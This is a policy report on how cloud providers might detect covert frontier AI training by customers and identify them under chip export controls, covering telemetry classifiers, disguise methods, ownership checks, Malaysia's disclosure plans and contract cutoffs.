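Researchers recorded nine kinds of reading once a second on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. The 1,404 runs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

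When the work was not disguised, the classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work. A version trained on eight of the nine chip models was more than 99 percent accurate on the ninth, so a provider might not need to build a new classifier for each generation of hardware.

At that error rate, a provider with 1,000 ordinary inference jobs would wrongly flag about 31 of them. Heim and colleagues had already warned that the 5 percent error rate of earlier classifiers may be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator. A provider that checks only its few largest customers would wrongly flag far fewer jobs. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask these customers to declare what they are running, compare the declarations with the measurements, and investigate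 doubtful cases before reporting anything.

Coarser records reveal much less. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to run language models efficiently on a shared cluster, used records of 500,000 jobs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to servers. The records didn't show which model a job was running, and the researchers could identify only 903 jobs as using a common type of program for serving language models. For privacy reasons, they chose not to read users' job scripts. Large training runs, which they weren't looking for, would have been easier to find. More than 80 percent of demand was for jobs on a single H100 or A100, so a job using thousands of chips would have stood out.

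### Storage and content

A long training run regularly saves a copy of its progress, called a checkpoint, so it can resume after a failure. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a full checkpoint would usually be several times larger than the 5.6 terabytes of weights. If the provider also supplies the storage, it can see very large files arriving at regular intervals. The training data is less conspicuous because it may take up only about 60 terabytes, an amount many companies store for other reasons. A customer can also keep its data elsewhere or bring it by hand, as the four engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur reportedly did.

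The code, the data and the model would show what the customer was doing, but providers don't usually have access to them. Providers generally agree not to look at customers' content without permission, except to keep the system running or to comply with a legal order.

### Bare-metal rental and confidential computing

On an ordinary cloud instance, the provider's layer of software can read the chips' telemetry. A bare-metal customer can block such software or return false readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results don't apply directly to bare metal, because they assumed that a cloud tenant controls only its own programs. If someone controls all the software, they say, monitoring would need protected readings, signed by the hardware so that nobody could replace them.

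Confidential computing hides the content of a customer's work by having the processor run the program in a protected area that the provider's software can't read. The provider may then be unable to read the customer's data even under a legal order. Without this protection, the customer relies largely on the provider's promise not to look. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, as do data center processors from AMD and Intel.

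The two reduce different kinds of visibility:

| What the provider might observe | On bare metal | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, network and length of rental | Still visible | Still visible |
| Power draw | Still visible from outside the server | Still visible from outside the server |
| Network traffic | Visible if the provider runs the switches | Timing and volume visible, content hidden |
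| Chip telemetry | Missing or unreliable unless the hardware reports it separately | Depends on what the hardware exposes |
| Storage | Visible only if the provider supplies it | Volume and timing visible, content hidden |
| Code, data and model | Normally hidden | Hidden by the hardware as well as by contract |

A customer that used both would still have trouble hiding the size of a training run, because the provider's bills, electricity meters and switches don't depend on the customer's software.

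Confidential computing could also give providers new information. A processor can issue a signed statement about the software it is running, which a customer could use to prove, for example, that it hadn't trained on a particular dataset, without having to show the provider anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated such techniques in working data centers. The techniques also need the customer's cooperation, so they are more useful for clearing an honest customer than for exposing a dishonest one.

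### Customers that disguise training

Covert training is harder to detect than the basic accuracy figures suggest, because the customer may change its software to disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier against 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving it after each round. Its accuracy averaged 92 percent against kinds of disguise missing from its training data. Accuracy was at least 99.6 percent when the customer's training ran on several chips in one server, because the traffic between the chips gave the classifier more evidence.

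The classifier did worst when the evader knew exactly how it worked. Detection fell to 43 percent for a disguised form of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving the rest unchanged. Gargiulo and Kulp also found LoRA harder to detect when they mixed it with inference. Their improved classifier detected it between 48 and 88 percent of the time, compared with at least 99 percent for their other three disguises. Adding a rule based on the dip in power at each update raised detection of LoRA to 98 percent or more. They set the rule so that it wouldn't misclassify any ordinary inference in their recordings, but it might misclassify some elsewhere.

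LoRA is the hardest kind of training to detect, but it is little use for training a new frontier model, which requires updating all the parameters. It is a bigger problem for anyone trying to detect small improvements to an existing model.

Disguising the training also slows it, by between 28 and 69 percent with the methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested. If the slowdown were the same on a large cluster, a run the size of Grok 4's would need between 114,000 and 267,000 B200s to finish in 90 days, instead of 82,000. The rental cost would rise from $1.1 billion to between $1.5 billion and $3.6 billion, and the larger cluster would be much more conspicuous to the provider.

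These costs were measured on single chips, though, and the largest servers that Rahman and Tajdari tested had eight chips. Their conclusion that disguise would be uneconomical at frontier scale is plausible but untested. They also point out that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, but a provider can't use this ratio directly unless it knows how much text the customer processed.

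The signature method has a different weakness in that it needs trustworthy recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added a small amount of training to the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It gave no extra false alarms, so a monitor would have had no sign of the problem. A cloud provider could make its own recordings before handing over the servers, but the customer's real work might then look different enough to set off alarms.

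Training may also become harder to distinguish from inference as developers' methods change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor and restrict chips, warns that the two may become too similar to separate reliably. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computing is inference even though the purpose is training.

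### What providers check and must report

Providers already look at some of these measurements, mainly to bill customers, repair equipment and make better use of their chips. Jiang and colleagues had been running their system since October 2024 on a platform for hundreds of internal users and partner organizations. Such measurement is consistent with Tan's observation that providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, because a provider can measure how well a training job is running without asking whether the customer should be doing it.

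The American rule in force since November 2026 mostly concerns who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers to investigate their customers' ownership, but its summary of the rule includes no general duty to classify those customers' work. According to the National Law Review, an exporter must treat it as a red flag if a data center refuses to provide enough information about its customers.

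Providers still need to ask about some customers' work. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions that companies now need to answer, including whether an intermediary is training models for a restricted company. A provider can't answer that from the intermediary's ownership records. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may need to know more about how customers use their capacity.

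The exception for recommender systems raises the same problem. Recommender systems and language models both need training, so a provider that has detected training still doesn't know whether the exception applies. The published experiments concentrated on distinguishing training from inference and other work.

Governments have also sought information about training runs and data centers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers, but not the companies that rented them chips, to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials would then know how large each site was, but not what its customers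 were computing.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit without reading the unit's data. The case shows that a provider can confirm a lot from its own records, but may overlook a problem for a long time if nobody points it out.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to CTech, the investigation, conducted with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, found that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 had amassed some 8,000 terabytes of material. That is more than 130 times the size of a large text dataset for AI training, which is 60 terabytes. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance.

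GeekWire reports that Microsoft had already looked into the military's use of its products and acknowledged that it lacked the visibility to verify everything. After the Guardian's article, the company announced a new review on 15 August and brought in an outside law firm. According to Lawfare, it announced on 25 September that it had ended the unit's access to some services.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had not accessed the military's content at any point. The review relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. It found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including figures on the military's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith also credited the newspaper's sources, who had information that Microsoft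 couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Microsoft could therefore have known from the start how much storage its customer was using and where, but it couldn't tell from those figures that the files were phone calls. The figures became useful once journalists had published a specific allegation to compare them with. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that Unit 8200 moved the surveillance data off Microsoft's servers within days of the article, weeks before Microsoft ended the unit's access.

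A frontier training run would be easier to recognize than a surveillance archive because its size would be suspicious. A film studio or a hospital could store thousands of terabytes, but few customers need 80,000 accelerators on one network. The provider would still have to decide to investigate, and in Microsoft's case it did so after a newspaper article and months of employee protests.

### Split jobs, whole buildings and fine-tuning

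If a program divided a run like Grok 4's equally among ten providers, each would see about 8,200 B200s working in step and could probably recognize large-scale training. None would know from its own measurements that nine other providers had the same customer. Because the sites have to combine their results, each provider might notice heavy traffic to a few outside addresses, but it could see only its own end of those connections. A provider may therefore be unable to tell whether its site is one of several linked data centers under the American rule.

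Seferis and Fist conclude that authorities can detect training split among providers, according to Rahman and Tajdari's summary of their research. Detection depends on each provider being able to classify the work on its own chips, so it fails if customers can disguise training as other work. Someone would presumably also need to compare the providers' records.

A customer could also train a model in stages, moving from one provider to the next. If each of the ten providers hosted the whole cluster of 82,000 B200s for nine days, none would see a complete run, and the total computing at each might fall below a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers track how fast a customer is computing as well as how much computing it has done. The rate would be the same during a nine-day stage as during a full ninety-day run, so the customer would be just as conspicuous.

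A tenant that rents a whole building may run its own servers, switches and storage, which leaves the provider with the contract, the list of hardware and the electricity meter. These show the scale of the operation but not its purpose. A public chatbot's power use tends to rise and fall with its users' day, while training and generating training data both usually draw steadier power. The power experiments measured individual chips, whereas a building's meter combines the power use of tens of thousands. The brief dips at the end of each training step might still show up, because all the chips in a run reach that point at about the same time. To learn much more, the provider would have to install its own sensors, which it may not want to do if the tenant is its main customer.

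Fine-tuning can also be hard to distinguish from training a new model. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta, which Tan judged large enough to fine-tune a frontier model, could also train a new model slightly larger than Llama 3 70B in about 90 days. The chip count, power draw and traffic might look much the same in both cases. The power and telemetry studies don't help, because they count fine-tuning as training and test methods for distinguishing training from other work.

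Storage records might show the customer loading a finished model at the start of a fine-tuning job, but an interrupted training run also restarts by loading a saved model. Fine-tuning usually takes less time than training, though a customer can run one job after another. Without access to the model or the code, the provider would mostly have to rely on the customer to say which kind of job it is.

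The distinction does not affect the American limit, but it would matter under an agreement that banned training new frontier models but allowed companies to adapt existing ones. A program that already had a capable model could then keep improving it on a cluster that looked to the provider like an ordinary business customer's.

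## How providers must identify their customers, and how well identification works

Customer identification, also called "know your customer" or KYC, is the set of checks by which a provider establishes who a customer is and who owns it. It is separate from workload visibility, which is what the provider can learn about the computation, and a provider can have either without the other. In 2025 Microsoft knew that the Israeli military was storing files on its servers, but not that the files were recorded phone calls. A provider that rents to a reseller may be able to detect a large training run through its switches without ever having heard of the company that ordered it.

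Providers learn who a customer is mostly from documents the customer supplies, whereas they measure power and traffic with their own equipment. A customer can therefore fake its identity more easily than the size of a training run, and the American rules depend mostly on identity.

### Beneficial ownership

A company's beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control it. Banks have long experience identifying them. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the US rule, in force since 2018. A bank opening an account for a company must generally identify each individual who owns at least 25 percent of it, directly or indirectly, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. The bank records each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number.

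Export controls focus on companies rather than individuals. The controls depend on where the customer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, have their headquarters, not where they are registered. The parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all registered in the Cayman Islands, so a test based on registration would clear all three.

The address of the company that signs the contract is even weaker evidence of who the customer is, because anyone can register a subsidiary abroad. Alibaba, for example, reportedly contracted through a Singaporean shell company. A Singapore address is "only the beginning of the analysis," according to lawyers at Torres Trade Law writing in Legal 500.

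Ownership percentages can also hide who controls a customer. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60 percent of a Cayman holding company, which owns 60 percent of a company in Singapore. The Shanghai company is entitled to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, of the Singapore company's profits, but it controls the Singapore company because it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. A provider would miss this if it looked only one level up, to the Cayman company, or if it multiplied the stakes and treated the Shanghai company as a minority shareholder.

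### The cloud identification proposal of 2024

The first American attempt to make cloud providers identify foreign customers was a response to hacking. Attackers abroad had rented American servers and abandoned them before investigators could trace the accounts. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records.

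BIS published a proposal three years later, on 29 January 2024. The law firm Blank Rome divides it into three parts. First, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programs. Second, the Commerce Department could have restricted access for certain foreign people or countries. Third, providers and resellers would have had to report foreign customers that they knew were training large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. According to *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), the identification programs would have had to be written and risk-based, and to cover current as well as prospective customers.

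Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Trump later rescinded the Biden executive order behind the AI reporting requirement, but this did not affect the 2021 order, so the government still has a basis for requiring customer identification if it wants to finish the rule.

Even if finalized, the rule would not have covered most of the rentals that journalists have reported, because it would have applied only to American providers and the foreign companies that resell their services. That could have included Oracle, but not Indosat or Datasection, which own the chips they rent out.

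### The H200 conditions of January 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened H200 sales to China to case-by-case review, with conditions on who could use the chips remotely. To qualify, an exporter must send BIS a description of the recipient's customer checks and a list of any intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. Military users, weapons programs and companies on certain US blacklists may not have remote access.

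The conditions also cover the models that customers train. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient won't pass on weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. The recipient also may not give prohibited parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

A data center in Shanghai that wanted H200s had to give the US government a list of its remote customers, which was much stricter than anything that applied in Southeast Asia at the time. A Malaysian-owned data center could import the more powerful B300 without a license and rent it to the same customers without reporting them. The list was also poorly suited to a large public cloud, since nearly all of a Chinese provider's customers are in China and the recipient of the chips would have had to name them in advance.

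An independent American laboratory must test the performance of each shipment, but the customer list doesn't have to be independently checked. BIS says it will routinely confirm exporters' certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, though its officials can't inspect a data center in China without Beijing's consent. There has been little chance to see how the conditions work, because Beijing was blocking H200 imports at the border.

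Outside China, the US government sometimes imposed similar conditions without a general rule. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that after abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration applied many of the rule's customer checks in individual cases or in agreements with particular countries. Most shipments to Southeast Asia did not need a license, so BIS had none to attach such conditions to. The new license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil lets BIS attach them.

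### Customer checks in the November 2026 rule

*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's long-standing guidance, sets out how much exporters should find out about a buyer. Exporters first decide whether a transaction has "red flags", or signs that something is wrong. If it does, they have to make inquiries. If not, they can generally rely on what the customer has told them, unless a specific rule requires more.

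The November 2026 rule requires more. Its license requirement depends on whether the seller knows that a data center will provide too much computing power to restricted customers. Under Note 3 to the new section, a seller that wants to show it didn't know must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the rule had applied when Aivres sold its 32 racks to Indosat, Aivres would have needed Indosat's screening information on INF Tech.

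The checks must establish whether any customer is subject to "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in the restricted countries. BIS, quoted in the National Law Review, says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs." If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, this counts as a red flag that presumptively gives the seller knowledge. The seller can still go ahead without a license if it resolves the red flag before the sale.

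Data center operators could previously keep their customers confidential and still buy chips, and sellers were safer not asking. With this change, an operator that won't disclose its customers will have trouble finding a seller. The National Law Review (2026) adds that sellers shipping without a license must tell the buyer to follow BIS's customer guidance and warn it about later changes of use.

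The rules are less clear about what a seller should do with some of the answers. The license requirement covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, but Holland & Knight points out that the required checks also cover control by people "located in" one. For example, an engineer living in Shanghai might personally own a start-up with its headquarters and staff in Singapore. The start-up would have no parent company in China, but the data center would still have to identify the engineer and tell the seller. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include this kind of control. If the engineer moved to Singapore, the start-up might pass both tests even though its work had not changed.

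The note, as Holland & Knight quotes it, also has no minimum stake. American rules that deal with ownership use quite different tests:

| Rule | Who must check | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| US bank rule, since 2018 | Banks, brokers and some other financial firms | Individuals owning 25 percent or more, and one person in control |
| BIS Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Exporters of any controlled item | Blacklisted entities that together own 50 percent or more |
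| H200 conditions, January 2026 | The exporter, through the recipient | Remote users located in eight places, or with an ultimate parent based there |
| November 2026 rule | The chip seller, through the data center | Any ownership or control by people or companies in a D:5 country or Macau |

The Affiliates Rule shows how hard the more precise tests can be to apply. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) explains that the rule extended blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted entities, directly or through other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters they had an "affirmative duty" to determine ownership. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 and left open a further extension.

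In August 2026, as exporters prepared for the Affiliates Rule to return, the law firm Parker Poe (2026) warned that no commercial screening tool could add up stakes held by entities on different blacklists. It also warned that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might make it illegal to obtain some of the ownership information BIS wanted. The first problem matters less for the remote access rule, because a data center has to identify a country, not add up stakes. The second could matter more. If Chinese law stops a customer from disclosing its owners, the data center is "unable" to provide the information, and under Note 3 this has the same effect as refusing.

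### Malaysia's disclosure plan

The countries where the data centers are located have mostly lacked equivalent checks. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, has gone furthest towards introducing some. On 12 November 2026, a few days before BIS announced its rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Malaysia would legally require data centers to disclose information including their electricity use and how many GPUs they import. He said the government needed to know where each data center was and which operators and large cloud companies were behind it. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects were operating by then.

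Johari was mainly worried about smuggling. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Comparing import and power records could help catch this. Ten thousand H100s running at full load draw about 7 megawatts, so if a site had imported that many and used only 1 megawatt, officials would have reason to ask where the chips were. Working out the number of chips from power use alone is much harder. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it "virtually impossible" and argues that varying power use and a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan.

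Neither figure shows who is renting the chips. In a written reply reported in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Johari said operators had not yet given his ministry details about their customers in China. The ministry would collect customer information as it introduced the disclosure requirements, which will apply only to GPUs under American export controls. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said the gap was understandable because Malaysia had never required operators to disclose their customers and most operators had signed confidentiality agreements. He suggested a confidential reporting system so that authorities could find the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

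The Digital Ministry expects to put its data center bill before Parliament in 2027, but existing Malaysian sites with large Chinese customers have only until mid-February 2027 to get an American license. On 18 November Johari said operators should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Six days later, his ministry had not issued an official notice because it was waiting for Washington to clarify the rule. The government was also preparing advice for operators on companies blacklisted by the United States, as Tan Ai Leng (2026) reported in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

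Malaysia has a reason to cooperate besides avoiding embarrassment. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion of its rule, and says it may also blacklist the foreign companies involved or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

### Intermediaries and resellers

Few of the reported rentals before November 2026 clearly show a provider failing to identify its customer. Indosat's chief executive defended serving Chinese companies, and Oracle presumably knew that it had agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent. Providers had no reason to hide their customers' identities from suppliers, because the deals were lawful as the rules were then enforced. A provider can now lose its chip supply over the same information, so providers and customers both have a motive to conceal it, and the earlier cases are weak evidence of how well the checks will work.

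Identification is hardest when several companies stand between the chips and the user. According to the Business Times, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. If so, YTL could have checked Speedmatrix thoroughly and found only a Malaysian company with a Singaporean parent. In colocation, an operator supplies space and power to customers that install their own servers. Royce Tan similarly says the operator may know little about who ultimately uses those servers.

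When an intermediary rents the compute, identity checks can work as designed and still miss the user. A Tokyo company, NowNaw, reportedly acted as an intermediary between Datasection and Tencent. Tracing a company's shareholders can reveal a hidden parent, but not a client. If an independent Japanese company trains a model under contract for a Chinese one, tracing its ownership won't reveal the Chinese company, though the November 2026 rule still covers the arrangement. To find out, the provider would need to see the intermediary's contracts or know where its money comes from. Katten describes the rule as looking through the direct customer, but to meet that obligation the provider still depends on the intermediary to tell the truth.

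Nvidia told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Vanguard USA. The cap is just under the 50 percent share at which BIS now says the 2023 control applied. A partner can comply only if it can tell which customers are Chinese, and one close to the cap has a reason to accept a Singapore address without checking it.

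### Spin-offs

A company can change its place in an ownership chain without changing its staff, research or customers. It might move its headquarters abroad, sell a majority stake to foreign investors, or spin off its overseas business. Companies often make such changes for ordinary commercial reasons, so a provider can't treat every one as evasion.

DayOne, the former arm of the Chinese company GDS, is a provider, but if it wanted to rent chips as a customer, the tests could treat GDS's remaining quarter share differently. That share is less than the half that the Affiliates Rule uses, and DayOne is no longer a subsidiary. But Note 3 requires the data center to look for any direct or indirect ownership from China, so the data center would have to report the stake. The seller would then have to judge whether GDS still controlled DayOne, perhaps through board seats or contracts.

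A seller checks a data center's customers when it sells the chips, but a customer that is Singaporean at the time may have a Chinese parent a year later. The data center's operator may then need its own license for the change of use. To detect such changes, the operator has to keep checking customers after they sign, even though it has the most to lose from finding one.

### Small marketplaces

Thorough ownership checks make little commercial sense for small rentals, because tracing a customer's ownership through two or three countries could easily cost more than the rental brings in. Spheron charges about $509 a day for a server with eight H100s, and many customers need one for only a few hours. Marketplaces, which match customers with the owners of spare machines, may have many such customers.

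The American rule mostly doesn't affect small customers, since a customer would have to rent 758 H100s to exceed the limit. But a provider can total a customer's rentals correctly only if it knows which accounts belong to that customer. If ten accounts each rent 200 H100s, and one company in Shanghai owns all of them, the total is 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit. If BIS also combines the rentals of unrelated restricted customers, as WilmerHale reads the rule, the provider would have to identify even its small customers.

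A marketplace's chips may also be spread across many owners' buildings. The rule treats sites as linked if they operate as a single pool, and listing separate machines on the same website probably doesn't meet that test. If it doesn't, a customer could rent from several owners without any of them exceeding the limit.

Evading identification would not help much with a final training run on the scale of Grok 4. It would help more with the small experiments that come first, because no provider is likely to trace the ownership of a customer spending a few thousand dollars.

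### Evidence from company formation

Nobody appears to have tested cloud providers' identity checks by posing as suspicious customers, but researchers have tested agents who set up companies this way. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012), in *Global Shell Games*, sent about 7,400 emails to some 3,700 agents in more than 180 countries, asking for help forming a company. International standards required these agents to find out who their customers were. The researchers wrote as fictitious customers and randomly varied what the emails revealed, so that some customers looked harmless and others showed signs of corruption or links to terrorism.

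Agents didn't ask for proper identification in nearly half of their replies, and didn't ask for any identity documents in more than a fifth. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding agents of the rules did not improve compliance, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made agents less likely to ask for certified documents.

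A minority of careless agents is enough to defeat such a system, because a customer can keep asking. If 22 percent of replies require no documents and each reply is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten replies requires none is:

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

The experiment is most relevant to the first step in hiding a customer's identity, which is to get a company whose owners are hard to trace. A provider may then receive genuine company registration documents that don't help it identify the owners. Public records may not identify them either. In August 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) ended a requirement for American companies to report their beneficial owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). On 17 November, two days before the remote access rule took effect, FinCEN proposed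 relaxing ownership checks for banks by letting them get ownership information from third parties, provided the customer certifies that it is accurate. The Treasury also directed the drafting of the remote access rule, which tightened ownership checks for data centers.

The comparison is weaker for the provider's own checks. The study measured how agents answered an email, and some might have asked for documents before completing the sale. It is also more than a decade old. More importantly, forming a company is a small transaction that thousands of agents can handle, while few providers could host a billion-dollar training run. A customer that is turned down therefore has little choice of other providers. A provider signing a contract of that size also wants to know who will pay the bill, although a large advance payment weakens this motive.

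Banks are a closer comparison for large rentals because they have continuing relationships with their customers. But regulators examine banks regularly, whereas BIS has no permanent inspectors at data centers in Johor or Jakarta. It relies on sellers to collect their customers' paperwork and on operators' fear of losing their chip supply. That fear is probably strongest among the few providers large enough to host a frontier run. A program that needed only 1,600 B200s could approach many more providers, so a few careless ones would matter almost as much as they did in the shell company experiment.

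## Who can cut a customer off, and what a cutoff costs

A customer can lose a rented cluster even if nobody finds out what it is doing there. The provider, its suppliers or a government may end a customer's access (a cutoff) because of a new law, a lender's concerns or a dispute unrelated to the customer's work. A covert program faces these ordinary risks as well as the risk of discovery.

### Who can end access

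| Who | By what means | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| The provider or its landlord | Disabling accounts, disconnecting servers, ending a contract or lease | Minutes, or weeks to months if it gives notice |
| The chip maker | Stopping deliveries, repairs and support | Days for deliveries, but installed chips keep running |
| The host government | Advice, orders, permits, searches and seizures | A day for advice, longer for anything that needs a new law |
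| The United States | Licenses, blacklisting, temporary export bans, pressure on American companies | A day once officials have decided, but deciding can take years |

Only the provider can stop a customer's work with a few commands. It can disable the account on an ordinary cloud instance or disconnect bare-metal servers from the network. Its contract usually determines how much warning it owes the customer. Amazon's standard cloud agreement has long allowed the company to end service for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or a government request. Customers that reserve large clusters negotiate their own terms, but few providers would promise to keep serving a customer that breaches export controls.

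When several companies sit between a data center and the user of its chips, any of them can cut the user off. On 24 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that bars them from buying advanced chips without a license. One of the six was Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, which rented 18 megawatts of capacity from DayOne. According to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*, DayOne began contacting its lenders the same day and told them it would end the Speedmatrix contracts within 90 days. Eighteen megawatts could power at most about 25,700 H100s, and fewer once cooling and the rest of the servers are counted. Any company using chips there through Speedmatrix would lose access to them, even though it had no contract with DayOne.

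DayOne called its lenders first because data center companies borrow heavily, and a bank that fears for its loan can press for a cutoff that no government has ordered. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, and its American banks then tightened the wording of their loan documents. The law firm Dechert warns lenders in *New AI Export Controls* (2026) that licensing problems can reduce a project's revenue and the value of the collateral. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Nobody had reported a cancelled loan.

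Nvidia has less direct control over customers because it can't end a rental. It said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. But it can quickly stop future deliveries. A week after the November 2026 rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Clusters already operating in those countries would keep running, though their operators might have trouble replacing failed servers.

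Malaysia responded to the blacklisting of Megaspeed on the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reports that the investment authority would tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. This was only advice, and the trade ministry threatened action only against companies that had broken a law. The advice also didn't affect Chinese customers renting openly from companies other than those seven. YTL, Speedmatrix's reported host in Johor, denied that its sites had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers. Tan Ai Leng reported that YTL also said the American rule didn't affect its business of hosting other companies' servers.

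The United States blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after officials began investigating it in 2024, and the blacklisting took effect in a day. The United States can also get customers cut off without formal action, as with Oracle's reported cancellation of its lease to Tencent.

### Nvidia's 51 percent instruction

In early November 2026, before BIS announced its rule, Nvidia reportedly told the cloud companies that buy its chips to limit their Chinese business, but accounts of the limit differ. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, says at least 51 percent of revenue had to come from outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* applies the 51 percent to a partner's services instead of its revenue. The Financial Times reported a 49 percent limit on Chinese customers that applied only to new business.

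These versions would have quite different effects on an operator that already depends on a Chinese tenant. Suppose an operator earns $100 million a year, $69 million of it from one Chinese company, the same share DayOne gets from its largest customer. If the threshold covers all revenue, the operator has to cut the Chinese company's business to about $30 million or more than double its other sales. If the threshold covers only new business, the operator can keep the tenant and need only find other customers as it grows, so the rule would mostly prevent new rentals rather than force cutoffs.

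In either version, the instruction is much looser than the American limit. An operator with 100,000 H100s that rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies would satisfy Nvidia but would provide about 65 times as much as the American limit allows without a license. Nvidia enforces its instruction commercially. Tom's Hardware reports that partners must also join Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tracking system for installed chips, to keep their official partner status. As with the February license deadline, this enforcement matters most to operators that want to buy more chips.

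### The rush to reserve capacity

In November, Chinese companies prepared for tighter controls. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing Nvidia capacity overseas, and that other companies had asked data center operators about reserving it. Smaller AI laboratories were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate, according to the Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. The story doesn't establish that any company signed a contract.

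Reserving capacity early would have gained Chinese customers little. BIS acted before Congress, and its rule gives existing sites 90 days to get a license rather than exempting them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power, "no matter when you actually started leasing." CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that he expected the rule to affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models.

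### Contracts since 19 November

Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal within days of BIS's announcement. It isn't public whether Moonshot had paid any of the roughly $75 million it had agreed to pay upfront, or whether it could get the money back. The company has since stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. The American rule applies worldwide, so it covers Europe too.

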